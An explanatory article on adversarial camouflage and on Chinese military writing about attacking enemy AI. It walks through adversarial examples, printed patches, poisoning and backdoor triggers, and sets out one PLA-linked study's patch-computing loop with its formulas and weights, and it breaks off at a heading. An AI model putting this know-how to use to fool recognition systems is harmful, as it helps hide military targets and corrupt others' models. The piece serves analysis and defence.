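# Adversarial camouflage and the deception of enemy AI in Chinese military research

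## What is adversarial camouflage?

Adversarial camouflage is a computed pattern or coating on a real object, such as a tank, ship or aircraft, that makes image-recognition software miss the object or mislabel it. It is a physical form of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Armed forces are interested because software now helps sort the images that drones, aircraft and satellites send back. Researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and in the Chinese defence industry study such patterns for aircraft, ships and vehicles. The method came from civilian computer science, much of it at Google, and military researchers in the United States and Europe also took it up.

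### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel, or three if the picture is in colour. A classifier is a model that gives the whole picture one label. It multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through a stack of layers to produce one raw score per label. The last step, called the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to 100 per cent. The classifier chooses the label with the largest share.

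During training, an algorithm sets the weights by going through many labelled pictures and adjusting them until the correct labels score highest. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) stresses that this process picks up whatever patterns the data holds, desirable or not. Some are patterns that no person would use to recognise a tank, and an attacker can exploit them.

A detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. This suits reconnaissance better than a single label for the whole image, since an aerial photograph may show forty objects or none. *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* (Yuan, Li et al., 2022) sorts detectors into two families. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then label them. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD do both in one pass, which is faster.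 Both kinds give each box a confidence score and discard boxes that score below a threshold. An attacker can therefore aim for a wrong label or push the confidence so low that the object drops out of the results.

### Why a small change can flip the label

The term "adversarial examples" dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched by computer for the smallest change that would make it give a label they had chosen. They found such a change for every picture they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell the altered versions from the originals. Random noise caused far fewer errors. In tests on handwritten digits, about half of the answers were still right with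 noise so heavy that people could barely read the digits, but none were right with computed changes less than a tenth as strong.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered the explanation that caught on. It argued that a picture has so many pixels that a tiny, well-chosen change to each adds up to a large change in the model's score.

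A toy classifier shows how small changes to many pixels can change a label. It takes grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and labels each one "tank", "truck" or "car". The raw score for each label is a weighted sum of the 10,000 pixel values. One photograph of a tank scores 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car", and an attacker wants the classifier to label it "car". The attacker brightens each pixel by 0.01 if its weight for "car" is larger than its weight for "tank", and darkens it by 0.01 if the weight for "car" is smaller. If the two weights differ by 0.05 on average, the gap between the two scores moves by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5 points. If "tank" loses half of this, "car" gains the other half and "truck" stays the same, the scores become 1.5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 3.5 for "car", so the classifier labels the picture "car".

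| Label | Raw score before | Share before | Raw score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.0 | 84.4% | 1.5 | 10.0% |
| Truck | 2.0 | 11.4% | 2.0 | 16.4% |
| Car | 1.0 | 4.2% | 3.5 | 73.6% |

No pixel's brightness has changed by more than a hundredth of the full range. If the attacker had brightened and darkened pixels at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the gap would typically have moved by about 0.05 points instead of 5. The attack is stronger on a larger picture, because the shift in the gap grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same.

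Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises it. On a simple classifier that distinguishes threes from sevens, it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent while the digits stayed legible. Lohn later carried out the same kind of attack with free computing time and published techniques. A common classifier had labelled a photograph of Georgetown University's Healy Hall a "castle" with 85.8 per cent confidence, a reasonable guess for a model with no label for universities. After the attack, it labelled the same building a "triceratops" with 99.9 per cent confidence.

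Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The error rate of one digit-reading network under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. This made the network more robust, meaning better able to keep giving right answers when someone or something disturbs the input, but its average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still above 80 per cent. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, and notes that it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Theorists are also still studying the problem, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

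### From edited files to printed patches

The early attacks required an attacker who could edit the image file. A tank crew cannot edit files on an enemy's computer and can change only what the camera photographs. Changes of a hundredth of the brightness range are of little use on a physical object, because paint, dust and shifting light obscure them.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility. They computed a small, garish sticker that anyone could print and lay next to an object. In their demonstration the classifier gave a photograph of a banana on a table 97 per cent for "banana"; with the sticker on the table the answer was "toaster", at 99 per cent. The objective they optimised was

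p̂ = argmax E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. A pastes the patch into a picture x at a place l after a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing. E is the average over many pictures, places and transformations, and the computer searches for the patch that maximizes this average. Because the average covers so many scenes, the patch does not depend on any one background, so the attacker does not need to know in advance what else will be in view.

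Brown and colleagues also trained one patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. It worked far better than pasting in a photograph of a real toaster, though it had to be much larger than the changes that fool a single known model on a single picture. A printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the frame. The researchers advised readers who printed the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

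A detector is harder to fool than a classifier because, according to NIST, the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales, and the pattern has to survive changes of distance, angle, light and camera. The toaster sticker would probably not hide anything from a detector. Brown and colleagues thought it worked by being more conspicuous than the objects around it, and they expected a detector to report a toaster and still detect the other objects in the scene. Hiding a vehicle requires a pattern computed for that purpose.

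### How it differs from paint and nets

Ordinary camouflage uses paint, netting or smoke to bring an object's colour, outline, heat or radar echo closer to those of its surroundings. This weakens the signal that reaches an eye or a sensor, whether a person or a machine then interprets it. An adversarial pattern leaves the signal strong and exploits the errors of one model, or of several models with similar weaknesses. The pattern can be conspicuous, and Brown and colleagues remarked that people who notice such a patch may take it for art.

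Adversarial camouflage has a narrow effect. Green paint in a green wood helps against every observer who relies on visible light, but a pattern computed against one detector may not fool another detector, or an analyst looking at the same photograph. A printed colour pattern also has no obvious effect on radar. Designers can make a pattern that fools a detector and still looks ordinary to people by limiting how far it may stray from a given picture. Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dye design, and it kept much of its effectiveness.

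Crude methods can also fool software. NIST describes a commercial system for spotting fraudulent web pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without computing anything. A fair trial of adversarial camouflage on a vehicle should therefore compare it with a plain coat of paint or a net.

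### Kinds of attack and how to score them

A targeted attack tries to make a model give one chosen wrong label, such as "car" for a tank, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error. *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review of the field, describes untargeted attacks as usually easier.

The attacker's knowledge of the model makes a larger difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can calculate the effect of every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but may be able to send the model trial pictures and learn from its outputs. According to NIST, this now typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries. It may work against a commercial online service, but an attacker is unlikely to be able to query an enemy's reconnaissance system. The attacker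 must then compute the pattern on a substitute, or surrogate, model and hope that it also works on the real one. How well it does so is called its transferability, which varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one digit-reading model on others, the error rates ranged from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair.

The usual measure of an attack on a classifier is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues define it as the number of misclassified adversarial examples divided by all samples. Other researchers count only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model misclassifies 10 of 100 pictures without the pattern and 55 with it, including the original 10, the rate is 55 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent (45 out of 90) by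 the second.

The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), which covers both boxes and labels. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough, commonly when the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. If a photograph shows ten aircraft and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, then precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 75 per cent, and recall, the share of aircraft found, is 60 per cent. A lower confidence threshold lets in more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and mAP is the mean of that area over all labels. Researchers report the effect of an attack as a drop in mAP. The drop does not show whether the detector missed the aircraft, mislabelled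 them or drew false boxes, a difference that would matter to a commander.

All these attacks target a model that has finished training, at the moment of recognition. Specialists call them evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false. Lohn gives the example of an attacker who first releases harmless code resembling a planned piece of malware, so that antivirus software learns to treat such code as safe. A backdoor attack combines the two methods. The attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later shows the same trigger to the finished model. A painted mark could serve as the trigger, but only if the attacker had already gained access to the enemy's training data. Adversarial camouflage requires much less, since attackers only have to decorate their own equipment.

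### The Chinese setting

Chinese interest in these methods is part of a larger idea, intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for a coming form of war that uses AI throughout weapons, command and reconnaissance. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of three steps. Mechanization gives the force modern weapons in quantity, informatization links them and draws data from them, and intelligentization uses AI to handle that data and speed up decisions. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) finds that official Chinese texts place intelligentization in its earliest phase and set no date for its arrival. In March 2026 a military spokesman named it among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读* (Guo, 2026) reported in the *Global Times*.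 A Chinese military expert said in the same article that work on it had only just started. When a force relies on AI to find targets, its enemy can attack that AI, and PLA writers discuss doing this to their opponents under the heading of counter-AI warfare.

The Chinese institutions that work on such questions differ in who runs them and what they are for. PLA universities and academies are part of the armed forces. The National University of Defense Technology, for example, reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. State arms makers such as China Electronics Technology Group and NORINCO develop and sell equipment. Most civilian universities answer to the Ministry of Education or a provincial government. Seven universities, including Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, instead report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees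 the defence industry. In *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, Murphy (2024) calls them neither civilian universities nor purely military academies and advises outsiders to judge them by the project, the people and the field. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), an update to an Australian database, also separates its nearly 100 civilian universities from 50 PLA institutions and 12 state-owned defence conglomerates.

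Papers from different kinds of institutions are evidence of different things. A paper from a PLA academy shows what the force's own researchers are studying, and one from an arms maker shows interest at a firm that might build the product. A paper from a civilian university often shows neither. For example, the review of attacks on detectors by Yuan and colleagues came mainly from Hangzhou Normal University, with money from the national science foundation and the city of Hangzhou. But a civilian affiliation doesn't prove that the research has a civilian purpose. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the winners of contracts with clear military uses included research institutions without well-documented defence ties. Even papers from military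 institutions are weak evidence about the forces in the field. Wang and colleagues, who read more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals, warn that such work may not represent what the PLA does in practice.

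## What do PLA writers say about attacking an enemy's algorithms?

Counter-AI warfare is military action against an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms or computing power. One of the clearest versions of the idea appeared in May 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, in the series Intelligentized Warfare Panorama. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) summarised it for Defense One, a US defence news site. According to this summary, the *PLA Daily* piece described attacking all three targets at once as the most reliable way to "break intelligence".

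| Target | Proposed action | Expected effect on the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inject junk data, slip in corrupted examples, change how vehicles appear to radar, heat sensors and cameras | Reconnaissance software misidentifies what it sees |
| Algorithms | Exploit a model's weak spots with logic tricks and specially made inputs, break its "reward" signals | The AI becomes confused and wastes time on fruitless searches |
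| Computing power | Strike data centres and links with weapons or cyberattacks ("hard kill"), flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise ("soft kill") | Computing capacity runs short and decisions slow down |

Altering a vehicle's signature falls under the data category. A signature is the trace an object leaves in a sensor, such as its radar echo, heat or outline. The proposal is to use coatings and emitters, which send out false signals, to make the vehicle resemble another type of platform, even in its engine vibration. This requires no access to the enemy's computers or knowledge of its model. But it assumes that the software has learned to recognise the type of vehicle the PLA is imitating, and that nothing else reveals the disguise, such as the tracks left by a tank with the heat profile of a lorry.

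Corrupted examples are harder to deliver. For a poisoning attack, the PLA must either break into the training data or plant the examples where the enemy will collect them. Planting them is plausible because an enemy that wants software to recognise Chinese vehicles needs many pictures of them. It has to take a good part of those pictures from the air or from space in peacetime, when the PLA can paint and arrange its vehicles as it likes.

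Adversarial camouflage is harder to place in the scheme. A coating that imitates a lorry's heat would deceive a human analyst as well as software, whereas a computed pattern may fool only software. The pattern reaches the enemy as data, through a camera, but it works because of a weakness in the algorithm, so it could equally belong with the specially made inputs in the second row. Singer and Graham mention coatings in their summary, but not computed patterns on vehicles. The scheme could include adversarial camouflage, but it is weak evidence that the PLA has chosen it.

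Attacks on algorithms depend on knowing where the model is weak. In commentary that Singer and Graham describe as "algorithm-versus-algorithm", PLA writers urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions. To do that, the PLA would need a captured copy, a good substitute, or a way to provoke the system and watch how it reacts. The writers also recommend scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms and manoeuvring in unexpected ways, so that the enemy's models have to process behaviour unlike that in their training data. Unexpected manoeuvre requires by far the fewest resources of these methods, and commanders used it long before AI existed.

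The idea of disrupting "reward" signals is more doubtful. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that measures how well it has done. Many such systems use the reward only during training and then act on what they have learned. An attacker could disrupt the reward in battle only if the enemy system keeps learning in the field or scores possible plans as it operates.

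Hard-kill attacks on computing power work only if the enemy depends on data centres and links within reach. A drone that recognises targets with its own chip can keep doing so after its link fails. Soft-kill attacks work only if the enemy has little spare capacity. Suppose a command post can check 200 reported contacts a minute, and the attacker adds 450 equally plausible false contacts to 50 real ones. If the post picks at random, it will check only about 20 of the real ones in that minute. The extra work falls mainly on the stages after detection, because a single-stage detector such as YOLO does roughly the same amount of arithmetic on an empty photograph as on a crowded one.

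Singer and Graham also cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks as soft-kill techniques. "Reversal" may mean reconstructing a model or its data from its outputs; the other three are familiar categories from civilian computer science. *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare* (Tong and Huang, 2024), a Chinese journal article from a research institute in Chongqing, treats the subject more generally. It discusses how attack and defence depend on each other and what this means for building forces and equipment. Its abstract lists no attack techniques, so it is probably not the study that Singer and Graham cite.

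### From better algorithms to attacks on algorithms

The idea that algorithms decide wars is older than the three-target scheme, and at first it had little to do with sabotage. In January 2019, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in PLA Daily that war was moving from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition", as The Washington Times (2019) reported. Systems confrontation is the PLA's established view of modern war as a fight between whole networks of sensors, command posts and weapons. Li expected the side with superior algorithms to predict how a battle would develop, see through the confusion caused by unprocessed data, and so win before the fighting began. He does not propose corrupting the enemy's algorithms in the reported passages.

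Two articles for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, interpret Li and similar writers in much the same way. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, describe Li as a senior colonel and deputy director of a university centre on war and crisis response. They interpret the "algorithm game" as a means of controlling how a conflict unfolds. Eastwood (2019), in *A Smarter Battlefield*, found that PLA theorists hoped for better awareness of the battlefield, while most Chinese military AI research went into hardware such as autonomous vehicles. Li therefore contributed to counter-AI warfare indirectly, through the implication that if algorithms decide wars, the enemy's algorithms are worth attacking.

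PLA authors had been telling their own side to acquire data, computing power and algorithms for years before the 2025 article listed them as things to destroy. In February 2020 a PLA Daily article urged the force to build advantages in all three. It said older warfare had a "human in the loop", while intelligentized warfare would have "data in the loop" and control over data would be the first thing to fight for. CNA (2021), a US research organisation, found the same three elements stressed across Chinese writing on intelligent warfare, although most of the writers did not define that term. Any AI system needs all three, so a writer could list them without having studied an American one.

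PLA writers first raised the vulnerability of algorithms as a warning. A May 2020 PLA Daily article on the risks of military AI said that breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when someone feeds them poisoned data.

In a PLA Daily article on "data risks" in planning, published on 1 April 2021, Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli called for using this fragility against an opponent. One of their examples is the Normandy landings. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to Calais for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs, so the figures suggested the wrong coast to German commanders. Xu and Shi expected such deception to spread from people to machines, in peacetime as well as in war. They warned that smart weapons could easily pick up bad data that an enemy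 had released on purpose and start to behave unintelligently.

Most of their article advises readers to protect themselves by collecting data from many sources, checking it repeatedly and cleaning it. Near the end, they also urge readers to become good at making and using bad data, both to hide their own intentions and to disrupt the opponent's decisions. They don't explain how to do this. Their closest guidance is a list of what an enemy might do to China, such as moving forces at short notice, disguising targets and simulating deployments that do not exist.

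On the same newspaper page, Zhao Xiangang proposed that the PLA compile its opponents' weaknesses into a "vulnerability library", as a basis for tactics and weapons. Zhao's example is Russian research on network-centric warfare, the US concept of linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network. According to the rules of thumb that Zhao cites, a network's power grows with the square of the number of its nodes, and its complexity with the cube. An attacker who found a weak point in such a network could do great damage with little effort. Russia responded by developing ways to destroy nodes and jam signals and navigation. Zhao does not discuss AI, but an attack on a model's weak spots would require a similar library.

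In May 2021 Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu predicted in PLA Daily that the growing importance of intelligentized warfare would give rise to ways of countering it, including "data-decoy warfare" and "algorithm-balancing warfare". They did not explain either term, but listed both among the threats that would make it harder for forces to survive. They also called AI systems black boxes with blind spots that people cannot predict.

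In an article on the same page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao recommended protecting forces with decoys, nets, coatings and colour-changing clothing. They cited the Yugoslav army, which by their figures kept more than 80 per cent of its fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing in 1999. They did not mention software that recognises targets. Camouflage and attacks on algorithms were separate subjects on this 2021 page, but the 2025 scheme combined them by using a vehicle's coating against AI.

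Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong wrote about drones two months later, again in PLA Daily. They discussed jamming, blinding and trapping unmanned systems, and attacking the ships, platforms and network nodes that keep a swarm together. Their oldest example of luring a machine is from 1982, when Israel used drones to make Syrian air-defence crews in the Bekaa Valley switch on their radars, then destroyed more than ten missile sites with weapons that home in on radar signals. These methods attack sensors, links and hardware, and would work even against a drone that uses no machine learning. The article is therefore a forerunner of the attacks on data and computing power, but it contains little about algorithms.

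In 2026 Chinese authors have written freely about a contest between algorithms, often without distinguishing between building better algorithms and damaging the enemy's. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of the National Defense University wrote in Science and Technology Daily in January that "algorithm confrontation" would become more important during the year, as advances in drones and in defences against them spurred each other on. A military article republished the same month by the website of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, deals more specifically with deception. Chinascope's summary, *People's Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare*, says the article describes AI-generated false targets that mislead an enemy's radar, communications and guidance together and draw fire onto decoys. This is deception carried out with AI, and the enemy systems it targets may not use AI themselves.

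A July article from China Military Online predicted that using machine learning in the electromagnetic spectrum would deeply influence joint operations and perhaps decide their outcome. Two PLA Daily articles were more cautious about what algorithms can do. One, from October, argued that technical superiority does not produce fighting power by itself, since muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command. The other, from early December, insisted that human judgement remains irreplaceable in decisions about war.

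### What a newspaper article can show about policy

Chinese military texts differ greatly in authority. The military strategic guidelines rank highest, and they rest on a judgement by the PLA and the Party leadership about the prevailing form of war. Puranen and Kukkola report that the current guidelines still define that form as informatized warfare, and that China has published no strategy document devoted to military AI. Its military strategies of 2015 and 2019 mention AI only briefly. Counter-AI warfare therefore has no known place in published Chinese doctrine, though the PLA's secret operational regulations may cover it.

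Textbooks such as the National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* come next. A chapter on attacking enemy AI in one of these would suggest that the PLA was teaching its officers the idea. For the three targets, Singer and Graham rely on a newspaper series, further commentary and the 2024 study.

Journal articles have less official standing than textbooks, but they can show technical knowledge that newspaper columns do not. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, reviews adversarial attacks, backdoors and defences for software that recognises targets in radar images. It is evidence that researchers inside the PLA understand these attacks. Because it also covers defence, it does not show what the PLA wants the knowledge for.

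Wang and colleagues call PLA Daily the PLA's flagship official newspaper and a primary means of communicating with the whole force. Between January 2024 and July 2025, they found one or two articles a month on how AI could speed up the steps from finding a target to striking it. The contributors ranged from an air-defence brigade to the Academy of Military Sciences, and other state media often reprinted the articles. Military newspapers also carry teaching material, such as Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written for a *People's Navy* series meant to help naval personnel understand intelligent warfare.

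The 2021 articles by Xu, Zhao and the others appeared under the writers' names on a page called Military Forum, which has a column headed "contending views". Publication there shows that the editors of an official newspaper found an idea acceptable and wanted soldiers to read it. Different writers raised this idea over several years, so it has probably gained some acceptance among people who write about war for the PLA. None of this shows that a commander has adopted it, that anyone has funded it or that a unit can carry it out.

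Attacking an opponent's AI is an obvious idea for any force that expects to face it, and writers in other countries have proposed it too. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes polluting China's language models, looking for flaws in its software that reflect how the organisations behind it are structured, exploiting the biases of China's leaders and damaging its computers with radio-frequency weapons. Like PLA Daily, it covers data, algorithms and hardware. It argues that the United States still has to create such a doctrine, so it does not describe existing US policy. In Taiwan, Zhang Zhiwei's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* advises the island's navy to use data pollution and tactical decoys against the PLA's AI.

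From the newspaper articles alone, it is safer to say that some PLA authors define enemy AI as a list of targets and that the official newspaper has published them. Singer and Graham go further than the articles allow when they conclude that the PLA itself sees enemy AI this way and has assigned the job of attacking each target, though they also draw on evidence from exercises and products. The subject may also be a fairly small part of PLA writing on AI. The main themes that Wang and colleagues list are the PLA's own use of AI and the weaknesses this could create, although they were looking for those themes and may have missed others.

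### Who "the enemy" is

The 2021 articles that propose or predict attacks on AI do not name the United States as the target. Xu and Shi write of "the enemy" and "the opponent", and they draw lessons from the US military's experience in the Iraq war, when useless information flooded its intelligence staffs. Li Shihua and colleagues refer to the world's major military powers. Yang and Gao mention American equipment to illustrate general points about drones. They cite reports that Iran captured a US RQ-170 reconnaissance drone by electronic deception in 2011, and they compare the price of a Predator drone, about $3 million, with that of an F-22 fighter, about $123 million. Zhao comes closest to singling out the United States, but the example is of Russia studying US networks for weaknesses.

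Singer and Graham's summary of the May 2025 article likewise refers to the adversary only as an "opponent" and an "enemy", and the advice to US planners is Singer and Graham's own. The American and Taiwanese proposals are more direct, since both name China or the PLA in their titles.

"The enemy" in these articles is a general term that could still include the United States. Puranen and Kukkola note that China's strategic guidelines point towards Taiwan and the South China Sea, where US forces are the strongest opponent the PLA could meet. A Chinese officer who reads "the enemy" may well think of them. But that is an inference from where the PLA expects to fight, and the articles apply equally well to any opponent that uses AI.

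## How does a patch make a classifier mislabel a military target?

The newspaper articles call for specially made inputs but do not explain how to make them. In August 2025, a team at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, the state-owned developer of the Long March rockets, published a method in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*. In *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe intelligent reconnaissance, in which AI finds and identifies targets in sensor data, as fairly mature and widely used, and they call research on camouflage against it urgent. They compute patches meant to make a classifier label tanks, helicopters and warships as civilian cars.

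The researchers call it "deception" when a patch makes the classifier give any wrong label (an untargeted attack), and "camouflage" only when the classifier gives the label the attacker chose (a targeted attack).

### The pictures and the classifiers

The military pictures come from a national contest in attacking and defending recognition algorithms. They show 20 classes of target, including early-warning aircraft, transport aircraft, airliners, amphibious assault ships, main battle tanks and howitzers. There are 26,200 pictures for training and 1,200 for testing. To provide the wrong label they wanted the classifier to give, Yang and colleagues added 1,450 training and 169 test pictures from Stanford Cars, a public collection of photographs of civilian cars.

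Yang and colleagues attacked two classifiers built on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, standard image networks about a decade old. They kept the layers that extract visual features such as edges and textures, and fitted new final layers for their own labels. In about a quarter of the training pictures, they filled a random rectangle, covering 5 to 25 per cent of the area, with random values. This is a common way to vary the training data, and it also helps a classifier recognise partly hidden objects. All of this ran on one 2080 Ti, a graphics card sold for computer games since 2018, so repeating the work does not require expensive hardware.

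The training data also included 1,200 patched pictures for adversarial training, so the classifiers had seen similar patches before the final attack. Yang and colleagues give no results for classifiers without this training, so its effect is unknown. They also do not say which pictures they patched. The test set has 1,200 pictures too, and if they used those, the classifiers learned the right answers in advance, which would probably make the attack look weaker than it is.

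### How the loop computes a patch

The program uses only pictures that the classifier labels correctly to begin with. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. It starts with a patch of random values.
2. It cuts the patch to a circle, turns it by a random angle, puts it at a random place and adds it to the picture.
3. The classifier scores the altered picture, and the program calculates the loss, a number that falls as the scores get closer to what the attacker wants.
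4. The program calculates the gradient, which gives for each pixel how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
5. It uses the gradient to change the patch, keeps every value within 60 brightness levels of zero, and goes back to step 2.

The formula for step 2 is

X_adv = M ⊙ patch + X_ori

X_ori is the original picture and X_adv is the attacked one. M is the mask, a grid with 1 inside the circle and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The random places and angles serve the same purpose as the averaging in the toaster sticker's formula.

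It is unclear from the description whether the loop makes one patch for all pictures or a new one for each. The difference matters in the field because a crew can't repaint a tank for every photograph the enemy takes.

The loss has two parts:

L = L_target + α · L_ori

L_target pulls the picture towards the label "car", and L_ori pushes it away from the true label. In the earlier example, the toy classifier gave the tank photograph raw scores of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car". If the attacker only lowers "tank" to 1.5, the classifier answers "truck", so the untargeted attack works but the targeted one fails. To get "car", the attacker must also raise its score above 2. With the weight α set to 0.25, and if both parts of the loss are plain scores, adding one point to "car" lowers the loss as much as taking four points off "tank".

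The update in step 5 turns the gradient G into new patch values:

p_t = p_(t−1) − δ · G / max(G) + η · (ε · G + G / |G|)

Here p_t is the patch after round t, and the weights are δ = 20, η = 1 and ε = 0.5. Yang and colleagues call G / max(G) the key-region term. It divides each pixel's gradient by the largest one, which concentrates the changes where they affect the scores most. They call the expression in the last brackets the momentum gradient term. It combines the gradient's size with its sign.

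For a pixel with the largest gradient, 0.4, the key-region term darkens it by 20 levels and the momentum term brightens it by 1.2. It therefore darkens by 18.8 levels per round and reaches the limit of 60 in about four rounds. A pixel with a gradient of 0.01 darkens by 0.5 and brightens by 1.005, so it moves about half a level the wrong way. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the two terms, as printed, work against each other, and it may be a misprint.

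The formula also keeps nothing from earlier rounds, although momentum usually means carrying part of each step into the next. The study cites *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) for the idea. That paper compares computing an adversarial example to training a model, so techniques that help a model cope with new data should also help an example fool new models. It also recommends attacking several models at once, but Yang and colleagues computed each patch on a single model.

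The loss and the update rule, which they present as new, both have close precedents. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) describes an earlier attack on face recognition that used patterned spectacle frames and divided the gradient by its maximum. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) uses the same pull and push with a penalty for visible changes, and calls the pair consistent with existing attacks.

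### What the patches achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the patches on a joint classifier that combined VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It labelled 95.7 per cent of the unpatched pictures correctly. The best patch computed on VGG-16 reduced this to 6.0 per cent, and the best one computed on ResNet-50 reduced it to 27.3 per cent. They conclude that gradient-driven attacks suit VGG-16 better.

The paper reports that the VGG-based patch made the classifier label 38.2 per cent of pictures as cars, but its own formula gives 42.5 per cent. The formula uses A_t, the share of attacked pictures that the classifier does not label "car". A_t is 57.5 per cent for this patch, so the other 42.5 per cent must be labelled "car". The 38.2 figure comes from subtracting 57.5 from 95.7, the classifier's accuracy before the attack. The subtraction should start at or near 100, because A_t is not an accuracy and the classifier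 rarely if ever mistakes an unpatched target for a car. With some of the weakest patches, A_t is exactly 100 per cent. The 4.3-point difference is the classifier's original error rate. On 1,200 test pictures, the correct figure is about 510 cars rather than 458.

With that settled, the published figures show what happened to all the pictures:

| Patch | Still correct | Labelled "car" | Another wrong label |
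|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on VGG-16 | 6.0% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| Computed on ResNet-50 | 27.3% | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| VGG-16, four smaller circles | 12.4% | 24.3% | 63.3% |
| VGG-16, without the pull towards "car" | 7.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| VGG-16, without the push from the true label | 8.1% | 39.8% | 52.1% |
| VGG-16, with a standard momentum update | 8.9% | 0.0% | 91.1% |
| Li and Ji's method | 22.9% | 11.6% | 65.5% |

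Even with the best patch, more than half of the wrong answers are other labels from the contest, most of them presumably military. A tank that the software labels a howitzer is still worth examining and perhaps attacking. The label "car" would protect a tank on a road much better than an assault ship, because a car in the open sea would make an analyst suspicious. The study tested no other target label. It also gives no results by class, so there is no way to tell whether the tanks or the ships were mislabeled as cars.

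Yang and colleagues tested the method by removing one part at a time, and the results match what the loss function predicts. Without the pull, the classifier is wrong almost as often but never labels a picture "car". The push adds only 2.1 percentage points of errors and 2.7 points of "car" labels, and the gain in "car" labels could be chance, since each variant has only one result on 1,200 pictures. The update rule matters more than its odd form suggests. When they replaced it with a standard momentum method, the errors remained but the "car" labels disappeared. They attribute this to the size of the gradient, which their rule preserves. The size of the steps may also contribute.

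Yang and colleagues also report beating Li and Ji's method by 16.9 percentage points on errors and 30.9 on relabelling. That method did far better in its original tests, reaching 99.9 per cent targeted success on everyday pictures with a patch on 10 per cent of the pixels. But Li and Ji's patches can completely replace the pixels underneath, and their published results are for the model they attacked. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Li and Ji's method also changed the pictures about a third less than the VGG-based patch did, so the comparison does not show which method is better at equal strength.

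### How large and how strong the patch must be

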